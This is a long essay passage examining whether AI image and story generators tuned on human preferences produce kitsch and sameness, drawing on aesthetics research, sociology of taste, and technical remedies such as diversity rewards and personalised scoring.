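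Fluency seems to affect belief as well as taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022) mentions evidence that people find a statement more believable when it rhymes or appears in a readable typeface. The same entry gives good reasons to doubt that fluency explains aesthetic pleasure in general. Many readers love the late novels of Henry James, which are notoriously difficult, and many viewers admire William Frith's crowded Victorian scenes. One defence is that the pleasure comes from finding something easier than expected, so a Bach fugue pleases listeners who expected it to be harder. This doesn't explain why people still enjoy Bach after thirty years, when they should know how difficult a fugue is.

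Graf and Landwehr, in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, divide the aesthetic response into two stages. The first is immediate and automatic, and produces pleasure or displeasure. If the viewer wants more, or the object offers more to work on, a slower, more deliberate stage can follow, in which the viewer may become interested in something that gave little pleasure at first. On this view, a test that hurries people mostly captures the first stage. A reader who stops halfway through the park bench story, for example, has had little chance to become interested in Bella.

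Fluency alone can't explain kitsch either, since traffic signs are easy to process but aren't kitsch. Ortlieb argues that personal associations explain much of the rest. A souvenir of Paris means nothing to someone with no connection to the city. Similarly, the stuffed lion probably works best on readers who once had one or whose child has one.

Ortlieb and Carbon add that the same person will want kitsch at some times and not at others. In their model, people have competing needs for security and closeness on one side and independence on the other. People who feel vulnerable look for familiar, comforting things. Once they feel safe and self-sufficient, they want something new and are more inclined to sneer at kitsch. A reader might therefore prefer Sam's story after a bad day and Tom's at the end of a good holiday.

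The evidence for this idea is thin. Ortlieb reports a rating study and two experiments that examined whether kitsch is more popular with people who value security over excitement, whether the way people cope with anxiety affects their response to it, and whether thinking about death changes their judgements of it. He describes the findings so far as inconclusive. If the idea is right, a preference score averages over people's moods as well as over people, so it gives a generator tuned on it no information about whether a particular user wants comforting.

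### Readers trained in the craft

Older studies had already found that people like AI writing. Klinge and colleagues report that in Porter and Machery (2024), people liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by real poets and were more likely to believe that a person had written them. Readers preferred the AI poems, which included the Byron imitation about the woman with a broken heart, because they were more straightforward and accessible.

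Kulka and Eco would expect trained readers to be harder to please. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers composed passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by each author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of human and AI passages and chose the better-written one, without knowing the source of either. No writer judged their own work.

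*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same contest with a smaller panel of 131 lay judges. A majority of experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, but a majority of lay judges did so in only 44%. In the larger panel, general readers chose the AI passage 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges praised passages that "flow well" or were easier to follow, as the fluency theory would predict. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were so unbearably long, although Wallace was famous for long sentences. The experts wrote more, and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images.

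The general readers did not share a love of smooth prose. Their judgements of quality agreed barely more than chance would produce (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the experts scored 0.41. The general readers disagreed about almost every pair but leaned slightly towards the AI on average. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz from The New York Times with a similarly small lean, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. Tuning with a light drift penalty would magnify even a lead this small.

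The second half of the experiment fits less well with the idea that people like AI prose for its kitsch. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works. Experts now chose the AI passage about 58% of the time. General readers chose it about 70% of the time, more often than they had chosen passages from any of the models that worked only from instructions.

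Training on the books removed most of the marks of AI prose. A detection program flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. The experts tended to dislike the earlier passages that the detector rated most AI-like. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link in the earlier passages and almost none of it in the new ones.

General readers liked the AI's writing more after the clichés were removed, which suggests that clichés were not why they had liked the earlier passages. Perhaps they had tolerated the clichés because the prose was clear and well organised. However, nobody asked these readers about kitsch, and a passage can be very sentimental without containing any clichés.

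The experts weren't objecting to AI as such either, since they came to favour its writing once it wrote like a particular author. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told some of them the source of the passages they had preferred, many said they could no longer trust their own judgement. They may have been too hard on themselves, because the human passages were also imitations, written to a detailed specification, and good writers aren't at their best when imitating someone else. The result is stronger evidence about AI's skill at pastiche than about whether a trained reader would choose an AI's own stories over a good novelist's.

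### A second look at the cottages

All these readers saw each passage only once, so their choices can't show whether people like kitsch less on rereading, as Kulka's view implies, or more, as fluency theory suggests.

The psychologist James Cutting supplied the best-known evidence for the fluency side in 2003. He briefly showed psychology students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings in class, showing the lesser-known ones four times as often. They later preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen the pictures in class. Psychologists call this preference for things people have seen more often the mere exposure effect. Cutting concluded that it explains a good deal about how some paintings become and stay famous, since people see them everywhere.

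But the paintings in that experiment were all good. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested whether exposure would have the same effect with bad ones. They used landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and pictures by Thomas Kinkade, whose glowing cottages later appeared often in the training data for Stable Diffusion. The participants were more than 100 students at Leeds. Midway through their classes, one group saw some of the pictures once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the pictures.

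The students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more often, but this did not happen with Millais's. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that liking for Millais's paintings rose, but in a blog post, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), the researchers say only that it didn't fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cutting later broadly agreed with their study, with some reservations about method.

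Meskin and colleagues infer that exposure helps people see how good or bad a picture is. The drop in liking for Kinkade would also fit Kulka's simpler explanation, that the students had run out of things to find in the paintings, or an even simpler one, that very bright colours become tiring. The study used only two painters, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Three of the researchers picked the Kinkades, and the label "bad" rests on their own artistic judgement.

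The experimenters' plans for a follow-up show how easily such a test can become circular. They considered using the work of Armen Eloyan, whose crude, thickly painted pictures had struck critics as deliberately bad. They dropped him because, after a while, they began to like the work and found some of the pictures funny and smart. If experimenters discard every bad picture they come to like, they are likely to be left with bad pictures that don't become more likable over time.

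### Repeated viewing of AI pictures

Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, tested whether repeated exposure to AI images changes how much people like them. Smith made 42 surrealist landscapes with the image generator DALL·E 2. People saw half of them three times, for three seconds each time, then rated all 42 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the larger of two experiments, with 303 people, repetition made no difference to liking, with averages of 3.13 for pictures people had already seen and 3.11 for new ones.

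This is only weak evidence against both theories. Nine seconds in total is too short to tire of a picture or to find everything in it. Smith also showed no human-made pictures for comparison, and dreamlike swamps are very unlike Kinkade's cottages, although Lorusso might call the swamps "normie weird".

Another of Smith's experiments suggests that liking may be the wrong thing to measure. Some participants rated how much each of 20 abstract paintings by people moved them, instead of how much they liked it. Their ratings averaged 3.19 for new paintings and 2.96 for paintings they had seen three times, while the liking ratings stayed level. The fall is more striking because Smith chose the paintings that had gained most from repetition in an earlier test. Kitsch is supposed to move people, but they might still like a kitsch picture long after it has stopped moving them. Smith didn't ask how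 moving the AI landscapes were.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this kind with AI stories, and the closest study of AI text is about conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a study in which 1,996 people talked to chatbots over a month and rated them after each conversation. The chatbots varied in how strongly they sought a personal relationship. People found the warmer ones more engaging and likeable at first, but the appeal faded over the month, and moderate warmth did better than high warmth. A rater who compared two answers on the first day would therefore have overestimated how appealing the warmest chatbots would be by the end of the month. Whether a sentimental story loses its appeal in the same way is a guess, since readers don't usually have a relationship with a story.

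*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a group of Chinese painters over time and found that their early excitement about AI pictures had given way to boredom. One painter said that AI works "all feel a bit too perfect" and become numbing after a while. Another felt indifferent when scrolling through feeds full of them. Professional painters also have reasons to resent these pictures, and interviews can't separate resentment from boredom. If the boredom is real, it differs from what Meskin and colleagues measured with Kinkade, because their students saw the same few paintings repeatedly, while the painters were presumably looking at new pictures every day.

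## Is wide appeal a fault?

Most readers who found GPT-4o's stories kitschier than the prize-winning ones, in roughly Kulka's sense, also enjoyed GPT-4o's more. Anyone who thinks this is a bad result has to explain what is wrong with stories that please their readers. Solomon's defence of tender feelings makes it hard to blame the sentiment alone, so critics usually blame the ease of such work or its popularity.

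### Easy on purpose

In *The Nature of Mass Art* (1992), the American philosopher Noël Carroll treats ease of understanding as a design aim. He defines mass art as artworks that mass technology produces and distributes, and whose makers lean towards choices that the largest number of untutored people can follow with the least effort. The technology isn't enough by itself. Jean Cocteau made *The Blood of a Poet* with the same equipment as Frank Capra's popular films, but he didn't design it for easy viewing.

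"Untutored" means only that people need no special training. In *Mass Art, High Art, and the Avant-Garde*, a reply to the philosopher David Novitz, Carroll (1992) gives the example of an English speaker who can follow a Jackie Chan film from Hong Kong without being taught how such films work. Carroll also allows that high art can be mass art, as *Oliver Twist* may well be, but holds that avant-garde art can't.

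Critics complain that mass art is formulaic. Carroll agrees, but explains that people can pick up the formulas the first time, and that each repetition makes the next work easier to follow. A Stephen King novel raises questions and then answers them, so readers know what they are waiting to find out, whereas the film *Last Year at Marienbad* raises one question after another and never settles them.

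Critics also say that easy work makes its audience passive. Carroll's counterexample is the reader of a detective story, who uses the genre's formulas to try to identify the murderer. *Currency and loose change* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of Carroll's later book on mass art, notes that none of these critics offered a durable way to tell an active audience from a passive one.

Carroll traces the hostility to art with wide appeal to a misuse of Kant, who described our response to the beauty of flowers and animal markings as free of rules and purposes. Later writers turned this description into a test for art, and a film designed to make people cry was bound to fail it.

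The detective story shows that a work can be easy to follow and still leave its readers plenty to work out. GPT-4o's story about Sam and the stuffed lion is also easy to follow, but it leaves nothing to work out. Carroll has a good answer to people who object to ease, but not to Kulka's complaint that kitsch adds nothing to what its audience already thinks.

The defence also fits generators less well than films. Carroll says art has to be easy to reach a mass audience, and that is true when millions watch the same film. But a generator can make a different picture for every user, so someone who knows a lot about abstract painting and asks for an abstract picture gains nothing from having it suit everybody else.

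### Cabbages and sunsets

The reviewer of Carroll's book also noticed that "pleasure" doesn't appear in its index. Pleasure is central to *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's (1984) book and the best-known attack on people who look down on popular taste. Bourdieu argues that educated people show their social rank by refusing easy enjoyment: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." These people learn to admire how a picture is painted and to find it vulgar to care much about what it shows.

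French surveys in the 1960s found that taste was linked most closely to education and then to family background. For example, respondents said whether a photographer could make a beautiful picture of various subjects, and picked their three favourite pieces of music from a list of sixteen.

| Answer | Working class, few or no qualifications (143 people) | Upper class, highest qualifications (71 people) |
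|---|---|---|
| A sunset over the sea would make a beautiful photograph | 88% | 65% |
| Cabbages would make a beautiful photograph | 5% | 27% |
| Chose Strauss's *Blue Danube* | 65% | 11.5% |
| Chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* | 1% | 29.5% |

The differences are large, but in every group, however educated, more than half the people thought the sunset would make a beautiful photograph. Its broad appeal resembles that of the blue landscapes in Komar and Melamid's polls. About half of those with few or no qualifications thought a first communion would make a beautiful photograph, compared with only 7% of ordinary graduates and about 25% of people with the highest qualifications. Bourdieu thinks nothing is more distinguished than finding beauty in something common, so in his view the most qualified people could like first communions without losing distinction.

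Difficult work can also make people feel unwelcome. A baker in Grenoble called it stupid when television variety shows used camera tricks to give a singer arms two metres long. Bourdieu's theory suggests that such viewers may have correctly understood the tricks as a sign that the programme was meant for somebody else.

But later sociologists have found that many well-educated people, whom they call cultural omnivores, like popular music and television as well as opera. Carroll makes a similar point about the United States, where President George Bush professed a love of country music and most of the elite probably consumed more popular art than any other kind. Researchers have also pointed out that Bourdieu had no data on ethnicity. Gartman (2016), in *Culture as class symbolization or mass reification*, objects that Bourdieu takes the idea of culture as class symbols too far and leaves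 people little power to do anything but reproduce the class system. Omnivores can still be snobs if broad taste has become the new sign of a good education.

Snobbery explains some, but not all, of the contempt for kitsch. Carroll argues that if high art were whatever the elite consumed, it would be as likely to include Garbage Pail Kids trading cards as paintings by Anselm Kiefer. People who use art to show their rank have to be able to recognise the right kind, so the works must differ in some way. Bourdieu makes much the same point when he describes an artwork as written in a code that viewers have to learn. If there is a code, someone who has learned it can find things in the work that other people miss. The surveys can show who had the chance to learn to enjoy Bach, but they can't measure how much there is to find in his music.

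Bourdieu's theory also suggests a problem with hiring experts as raters to rid generators of kitsch. The experts' choices would reflect whatever habits of refusal they had learned along with their knowledge, and the generator would then reproduce those habits in its output for everyone.

### Pictures nobody would have paid for

Kommers and colleagues ask why slop keeps increasing if it has so little value. They answer that people want more content than human makers can supply. Plenty of pictures already exist, but each person would enjoy some that nobody has made because too few other people want them.

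Suppose 30 people would each pay $2 for a picture of their village football team as medieval knights, and an illustrator would charge $200. The picture is worth $60 to them in total, so nobody commissions it. If a generator can make it for a few cents, they get their picture. Economists use the term "optimum product diversity" for the balance between what variety is worth to people and what it costs to produce. Cheap generation moves that balance towards many more products, so on this view generators add to the variety of culture.

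They add variety of subject, at least. The knights may still have the same golden light as everyone else's pictures.

The argument shows that somebody wanted the picture, but not that they wanted it much. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that content doesn't have to be very rewarding when it costs almost nothing. Meeting a demand can also be harmful. For example, they mention dictators who could use slop to produce enough propaganda to keep popular support.

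They argue separately that slop has aesthetic value, partly because critics have been wrong before. Greenberg's examples of kitsch included the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's songwriting industry, and the illustrations of Norman Rockwell. People now call the songs the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum. This is a good reason not to dismiss a whole category of work, but a weaker reason to expect much from any one example, because the songs people still sing are a small selection from an enormous output.

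Their more interesting claim is that people can use inferior material to say something that matters to them. One person might feel that a picture of themselves walking on the moon captures their state of mind, and another might get more from talking to a simulated Power Ranger than from a wiser adviser. Schmalzried's account of kitsch as enjoyment of one's own emotions allows for such uses. A critic who looks only at the moon picture will miss most of its value to the person in it.

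### When the user asked for something else

These defences work best against the complaint that the pictures are poor. Critics of generators often combine it with two separate complaints, that the pictures are too alike and that the generator doesn't follow the user's request. If someone asks for a bleak harbour and gets a golden one, the generator hasn't followed the request. If a thousand people ask for a harbour without mentioning the light, and all get golden light, the generator has followed every request but the pictures are alike. Any one of those pictures might also be poor, whether or not others resembled it.

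Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may reasonably favour general taste by default, but they object when it does so even if the user explicitly asks for something else. They compare a generator to Photoshop, whose users would find it absurd if the program restricted which artistic styles they could use or how much they could blur a photograph. They argue that a generator is a tool for carrying out its users' intentions, so it shouldn't replace those intentions with the taste of an average person.

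One objection is that companies need to restrict what generators make for safety. Guo and colleagues reply that this confuses content that harms or targets people with content that is merely gloomy or grotesque. A picture of a decaying house or a frightened face endangers nobody. Another objection is that most users prefer attractive pictures. That would matter more if those users had to give something up, but Nano Banana's success with both attractive and unattractive pictures suggests that they don't.

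They go too far in calling the present approach "aesthetic authoritarianism" and saying that it removes the user's capacity to dissent. A user who can't get a bleak harbour from one generator can try another or draw it by hand. The charge would be more serious if every generator had the same aesthetic bias, or if people came to depend on generators for most of their pictures. They need only argue that someone asked a tool for one thing and got another.

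Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) suggest a different basis for a similar conclusion (this is the AI researcher Micah Carroll, not the philosopher of mass art). They argue that developers should align AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles and are agreed on by everyone with a stake in them, rather than with the preferences of users, developers or humanity as a whole. A human illustrator's role, for example, includes following the brief but also warning the client when it won't work.

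We can show that a generator has failed to follow a request by comparing the request with the result, without a theory of kitsch. The complaint would be just as strong if someone asked for a Christmas card with a kitten on it and got an austere abstract painting, however good the painting was. A generator that follows instructions perfectly will produce a great deal of kitsch, because many people ask for it.

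### A thousand golden harbours

The people who got golden harbours may all be pleased with them and still face a collective-action problem, in which each person makes a sensible choice but the combined result is worse for everyone.

Suppose 1,000 people each make a picture and share it with the others. Each can accept the golden default, which gives them 10 units of enjoyment, or spend some effort on something unusual, which gives them 8. Each unusual picture also gives every other person 0.01 units, because they enjoy seeing something different. Someone who makes an unusual picture therefore loses 2 units, while the others gain about 10 in total.

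If everybody accepts the default, each person gets 10. If everybody makes something unusual, each gets 8 from their own picture and about 10 from the others, for a total of 18. Everyone would be better off that way, but no one has a reason to start, because each person gets 2 more units from choosing the default, whatever the others do. A company that measured only how much users liked their own pictures would conclude that the golden default was a great success.

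The same sum also shows what the argument depends on. If c is what a person gives up by making something unusual, v is what each unusual picture is worth to each other person, and n is the number of people, variety is worth the sacrifice only if

v × (n − 1) > c

If v were 0.001 instead of 0.01, an unusual picture would give the others only about 1 unit in total, less than the 2 its maker gave up, and everyone would be better off with golden harbours. Nobody seems to have measured v for pictures or stories. It probably also falls as more people make unusual pictures, so the best outcome may need only some people to depart from the default.

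There is some reason to think v isn't zero. The Chinese painters who grew bored with AI pictures were looking at other people's, not their own. In Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, the models did well individually but less well as a group. Variety is also useful in the longer term, because artists learn from one another's work and a generator trained on a thousand golden harbours will have little else to imitate.

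This argument is a reply to Kommers and colleagues' point about demand, but it doesn't dispute that point. People's choices show what they want for themselves, but not how much they would have valued someone else's unusual picture, because they never had the chance to choose it. The developer can do more about this than any user, since one change to the default affects all thousand pictures.

The problem of sameness doesn't depend on a theory of kitsch either, since it would also arise if the generator gave everyone a superb but nearly identical etching. A theory of kitsch might help explain why the generator defaults to golden harbours rather than etchings, but making its images more varied wouldn't necessarily make them less kitsch.

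### What popularity can't settle

Only the complaint that each picture is poor needs a theory of kitsch. Most AI pictures and stories now avoid the faults critics find in beginners' work, and plenty of people enjoy them. Someone who still thinks they are poor has to say what they lack. Kulka offers one of the few answers, which is that they don't enrich our associations.

The Point's *AI Art and Kitsch* defends this kind of judgement against critics who would replace it with politics. It describes several writers who condemn the AI pictures shared by Donald Trump's supporters as cruel or fascist. It replies that the people who post the pictures presumably like them, and that plenty of people say abstract painting and brutalist buildings hurt them too, so adding up pleasures and pains can't settle whether art is good. The essay argues that defending standards at all means accepting that what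 is good can't be reduced to what is popular.

The essay's main example is a picture from the White House's X account of Trump standing in the Colosseum. Tattered American flags hang from the ruins, and the crowd seems to be wearing First World War helmets. The essay objects that nothing in the picture explains the flags or the helmets. They only help convey that Trump is a man in an arena, which the caption already says. This objection is close to Kulka's test of replacing a picture with a label, and anyone can check it by looking at the picture, whatever their politics or schooling.

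The essay is less convincing when it claims that every AI picture made to underline a point must be kitsch. Goya's prints of the horrors of war underline a point, and they also show viewers things they would not have learned from the point alone. Whether a picture of this kind is kitsch depends on whether it adds anything to its point, so each one has to be judged separately.

The Point admits that there is an elitist logic in every haughty dismissal of kitsch. Its example of someone who combined high standards with egalitarian politics is Greenberg, who won't reassure many people, because he wanted socialism but thought that true art depended on the rich and cultivated. A better reply is that people without any special education often separate quality from enjoyment, as when they say that they love a film and that it is terrible. Preference scores can't record this distinction if raters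 say only which output they prefer.

If people's taste and aesthetic value can differ, it might be a mistake to build a generator that matches that taste exactly. *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (Helliwell, 2024) argues for a version of this view. The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, and discussions of it usually concern moral values such as human life and wellbeing. Helliwell points out that the problem, as usually stated, also covers aesthetic values, and argues that we don't want full alignment with them. *The Art of Misalignment*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview with Helliwell, discusses the possibility that future AI could create aesthetic value by challenging human tastes.

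Art history gives this some support. Guo and colleagues mention Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art, which were all rejected before they were accepted. A scorer trained on the public's choices in 1905 would probably have given the Fauves low marks, and a generator tuned on it would have kept producing what people already liked. Tuning on preference scores ties a generator to the raters' taste at the time they chose, but people's taste changes, partly because artists ignore what people currently like.

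But departing from human taste isn't valuable in itself. The glossy, oily pictures that Flux produced after tuning on HPSv2.1 also departed from what people like, and few people would call them a new artistic movement. Somebody has to judge the pictures to tell a promising departure from a fault, and they can't rely on popularity because both kinds may be unpopular at first.

Helliwell's argument can also conflict with the one about obedience. A generator that challenged its users' tastes regardless of what they asked for would be as disobedient as one that beautified everything. But the conflict is limited, because most requests leave a lot unspecified. If someone asks for a harbour and doesn't mention a style, the generator can surprise them without disobeying, though someone who asks for a kitten in a Santa hat probably wants what they described.

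## Can training for approval avoid the narrowing?

Since most requests leave a lot unspecified, developers can change what a generator does by default without going against users' instructions. They can tune it on one clear taste instead of the pooled tastes of many people, reward it for variety, fit it to each user, or choose their raters more carefully. They can also leave the default alone and make the generator better at following unusual requests. These remedies address different problems. A generator rewarded for variety, for example, might learn to draw many different harbours but still add golden light when someone asks for a bleak one.

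### One team's taste

In 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, released FLUX.1 Krea, which they had tuned to the taste of Krea's own team. Krea argued that a generator trained on pooled aesthetic preferences satisfies nobody. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator trained on either user's choices will be good at something, but one trained on both will lean too weakly towards each style to please either user. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), which summarises Krea's findings, describes the usual compromise as simple symmetrical compositions with softened textures. It also reports that fewer than a million excellent samples were enough for this kind of tuning.

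The argument is only half right, because in the earlier example of two groups with opposite tastes, both were fairly happy with harbours. A generator that drew only abstraction would please one group and repel the other. Choosing a single taste therefore helps everyone only if people can pick from several generators. Krea has made this easier by releasing a version of its later model, Krea 2, without the final stages of tuning, so users can train it towards their own taste.

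FLUX.1 Krea followed requests for unattractive pictures fairly well in Guo and colleagues' tests, but it also seems to please people in general. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, calls the model "opinionated" but reports that it does about as well as the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in tests of human preference. Since its pictures still appeal broadly, Avenarius would have had no reason to stop calling them kitsch.

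Krea wanted to get rid of the oversaturated "AI look", but a generator can avoid one formulaic style by adopting another. According to *FLUX 1 Krea*, a third-party guide, the developers found mode collapse useful because it concentrated the output on the kinds of picture they considered ideal.

### A reward for variety

Krea 2 went back to a pooled score. Lee and colleagues trained its aesthetic reward model on choices between pairs of pictures, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They also tried an AI judge that picks between two pictures, but the Bradley-Terry model was more efficient for scoring large numbers of pictures.

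To keep the pictures varied, Lee and colleagues relied partly on a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into the kind of detailed caption the image generator learned from. If someone types "a harbour", the expander might add fog, fishing boats and a woodcut style. They had another language model shorten detailed captions into casual requests, then trained the expander to do the reverse. Next they tuned it with rewards for picture quality and for keeping to the user's request.

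An expander tuned in this way can settle on a single safe style. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues added a reward for visual differences between pictures made from the same request. They tried phasing it out, but the pictures quickly became less varied once its weight was too small, so they kept it throughout training. They give no figures for this drop, but it suggests that the expander had not learned to keep its pictures varied without the reward, and that the other rewards kept pushing it back towards the safe style.

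The expander can vary only what the user left open, so this remedy reduces sameness without making the generator follow prompts less closely. It doesn't make any single picture more interesting. By Kulka's standard, pictures of a foggy harbour, a snowy one and a moonlit one could each still convey no more than a label would.

### Ten stories in nine genres

The simplest remedies don't work well for stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten LLMs were more alike than human stories, and that neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid made a meaningful difference. Verbalized sampling recovers some variety without training. Other researchers have changed the training itself.

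They reward variety in several ways. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a version of DPO, called DivPO, that prefers rare good answers to common poor ones. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the reward combines an answer's quality with how far its meaning differs from that of other answers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) introduces DQO, which scores a whole group of answers by the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is

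1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, while two with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75. All three papers report more variety with no loss of quality.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, had people compare DQO with their own method, DivLM. To make DivLM, they trained the base model Llama 3.1 further on novels and stories, then added back 60% of the changes that had turned the original base model into an assistant. Adding back more made the model more reliable but less varied. They had it write ten stories for each prompt. Stories that reached a minimum quality earned extra reward if the ten were spread evenly over nine genres, three tones and three narrative styles, and if they didn't reuse one another's names.

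Three people rated each set of five stories from 1 to 5:

| Method | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Diversified DPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |

Diversified DPO, an earlier method that builds a measure of variety into DPO, produced stories here that hardly ever reached an ending. They still scored as the most varied of the three on a computer measure of differences in meaning. The human raters may have given little credit for differences between bad stories.

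The raters didn't compare DivLM with the original assistant or with human writers. On the computer measure, the original assistant's stories varied 42% as much as human stories did, and DivLM's varied 76% as much.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos begin by complaining that a model's stories can vary in surface details while following the same course. But genre, tone, style and names can all change while the plot stays the same. For example, a ghost story and a western can both end with a son forgiving his father. Adorno would want to know how many of DivLM's stories share a plot despite such differences.

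### Forty blues and four nights

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer differently depending on which of six numbered roles it receives. Training rewards each answer for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores that answer above a threshold based on the original model's answers. In 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40.

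On open-ended questions, MoDA raised the model's variety score from 0.132 to 0.482, while DivPO reached only 0.274. MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven standard tests from 62.9% to 73.2%, compared with 66.2% for DivPO. But these tests cover subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, so they are a poor measure of writing quality. On a different set of open-ended prompts, MoDA raised the quality score from 4.58 to 5.47 when the model answered directly, but lowered it from 4.90 to 3.39 when the model reasoned first.

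One of the examples fits Adorno's critique. When asked six times for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named it once and *The Great Gatsby* once. Its other four answers were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These are real books by different authors, but the model seems to vary its answers in a formulaic way.

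If the prompt doesn't mention a role, the model returns to its standard behaviour. Someone who simply asks for a book will probably still get *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

### Learning to pass for human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, reward resemblance to human writing instead of difference. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell human stories from the generator's. A story earns a reward only if an AI judge prefers it to a human story, and the size of the reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. For a perfect discriminator, that probability is

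share of human stories like this / (share of human stories like this + share of generated stories like this)

When Damani and colleagues tuned a model only to win the judge's comparisons, more than half of its stories were ominous, compared with 10% of human ones. Suppose the discriminator scored stories only on tone. If half the generator's stories were ominous, a winning ominous story would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other winning story would score 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The generator could raise its reward by writing fewer ominous stories until it matched the human 10%, when both kinds would score 0.5. Ordinary preference scores don't fall when one kind of story becomes too common.

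The method raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22% and kept its range of styles close to the human range. Tuning for the judge alone produced a slightly higher win rate but reduced the model's range of styles considerably, and a heavier drift penalty restored only part of it.

The ominous stories also fit poorly with the theory of kitsch, which would predict cheerful ones. An AI judge's preferences can evidently be narrow without being sweet. The human stories came from Reddit, and Damani and colleagues kept those that other users had scored highly, so their generator learned the range of stories that had already won approval. That range is wider than a single formula, but Kulka wouldn't expect every popular Reddit story to enrich readers' associations.

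### A score for each user

If pooling is the problem, developers could stop pooling. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, condense about 512 visual attributes, such as colour palette and mood, into 50 dimensions. A user's score for a picture is then the sum, over the 50 dimensions, of

(g + b) × s

where s is the picture's rating on that dimension, g is the weight that people in general give it, and b is this user's departure from the general weight. The method learns b from the user's past choices between pairs of pictures, with a penalty that keeps it small unless those choices support a larger value. To make a picture, it repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the user's score, and leaves the generator itself unchanged.

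For users with 31 to 60 past choices, the personal scores predicted about 77% of new choices, compared with 69% for one set of weights shared by everyone. Random guessing would get 50%, so shared taste accounts for 19 of the 27 points above chance. The personalised pictures won 63% of comparisons with pictures from the ordinary generator.

Other results are more modest. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, had 15 people rate each of about 5,000 recent AI pictures. Their personal predictor correctly ordered 66.3% of pairs for people whose ratings it had not trained on, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which ignores who is looking. For text, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models predict individual preferences poorly, and that greater general ability doesn't solve the problem.

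Adorno would object that a personal variant of a standard product is still standard. He and Horkheimer thought the differences between Chrysler's cars and General Motors' were basically illusory. The design of these systems partly supports the objection. In Bai and colleagues' method, every user has the same 50 dimensions, and the training for each dimension also favours pictures that people in general prefer. Maerten and colleagues estimate a new user's taste by blending those of similar users, which is close to putting the person in a market segment.

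But Maerten and colleagues also found that people preferred pictures optimised for them to pictures optimised for somebody else, so the differences can't be wholly illusory. They might still be superficial, as when a buyer prefers a red car to a blue one of the same model. To find out, an experimenter could give the same prompt to versions of the generator personalised for many different users, and check whether the pictures differ in composition or only in colour.

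Krea's *K2 Studio* is a commercial version of the idea. Users build a "taste profile" by liking and disliking pictures, adding reference images and writing their own rules. Adorno's objection applies less to the written rules, because they let users do more than choose from a fixed set of options. Users can also save a profile as a template and share it with colleagues. The whole team then works from one shared taste instead of each person's own, which is what a brand wants if it needs a repeatable look.

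### Would experts choose better?

Using expert raters is the most direct way to address the complaint that individual works are poor. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Their agreement could reflect good judgement or, as Bourdieu would suspect, the habits of a few writing programmes.

Repeated exposure could help show whether experts notice more than general readers or have a different taste. If general readers come to prefer the experts' choices after several readings, the experts probably noticed something that other people can find with time. The Leeds students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, which is slight evidence for this. If general readers still don't prefer the experts' choices, the experts may just have a different taste.

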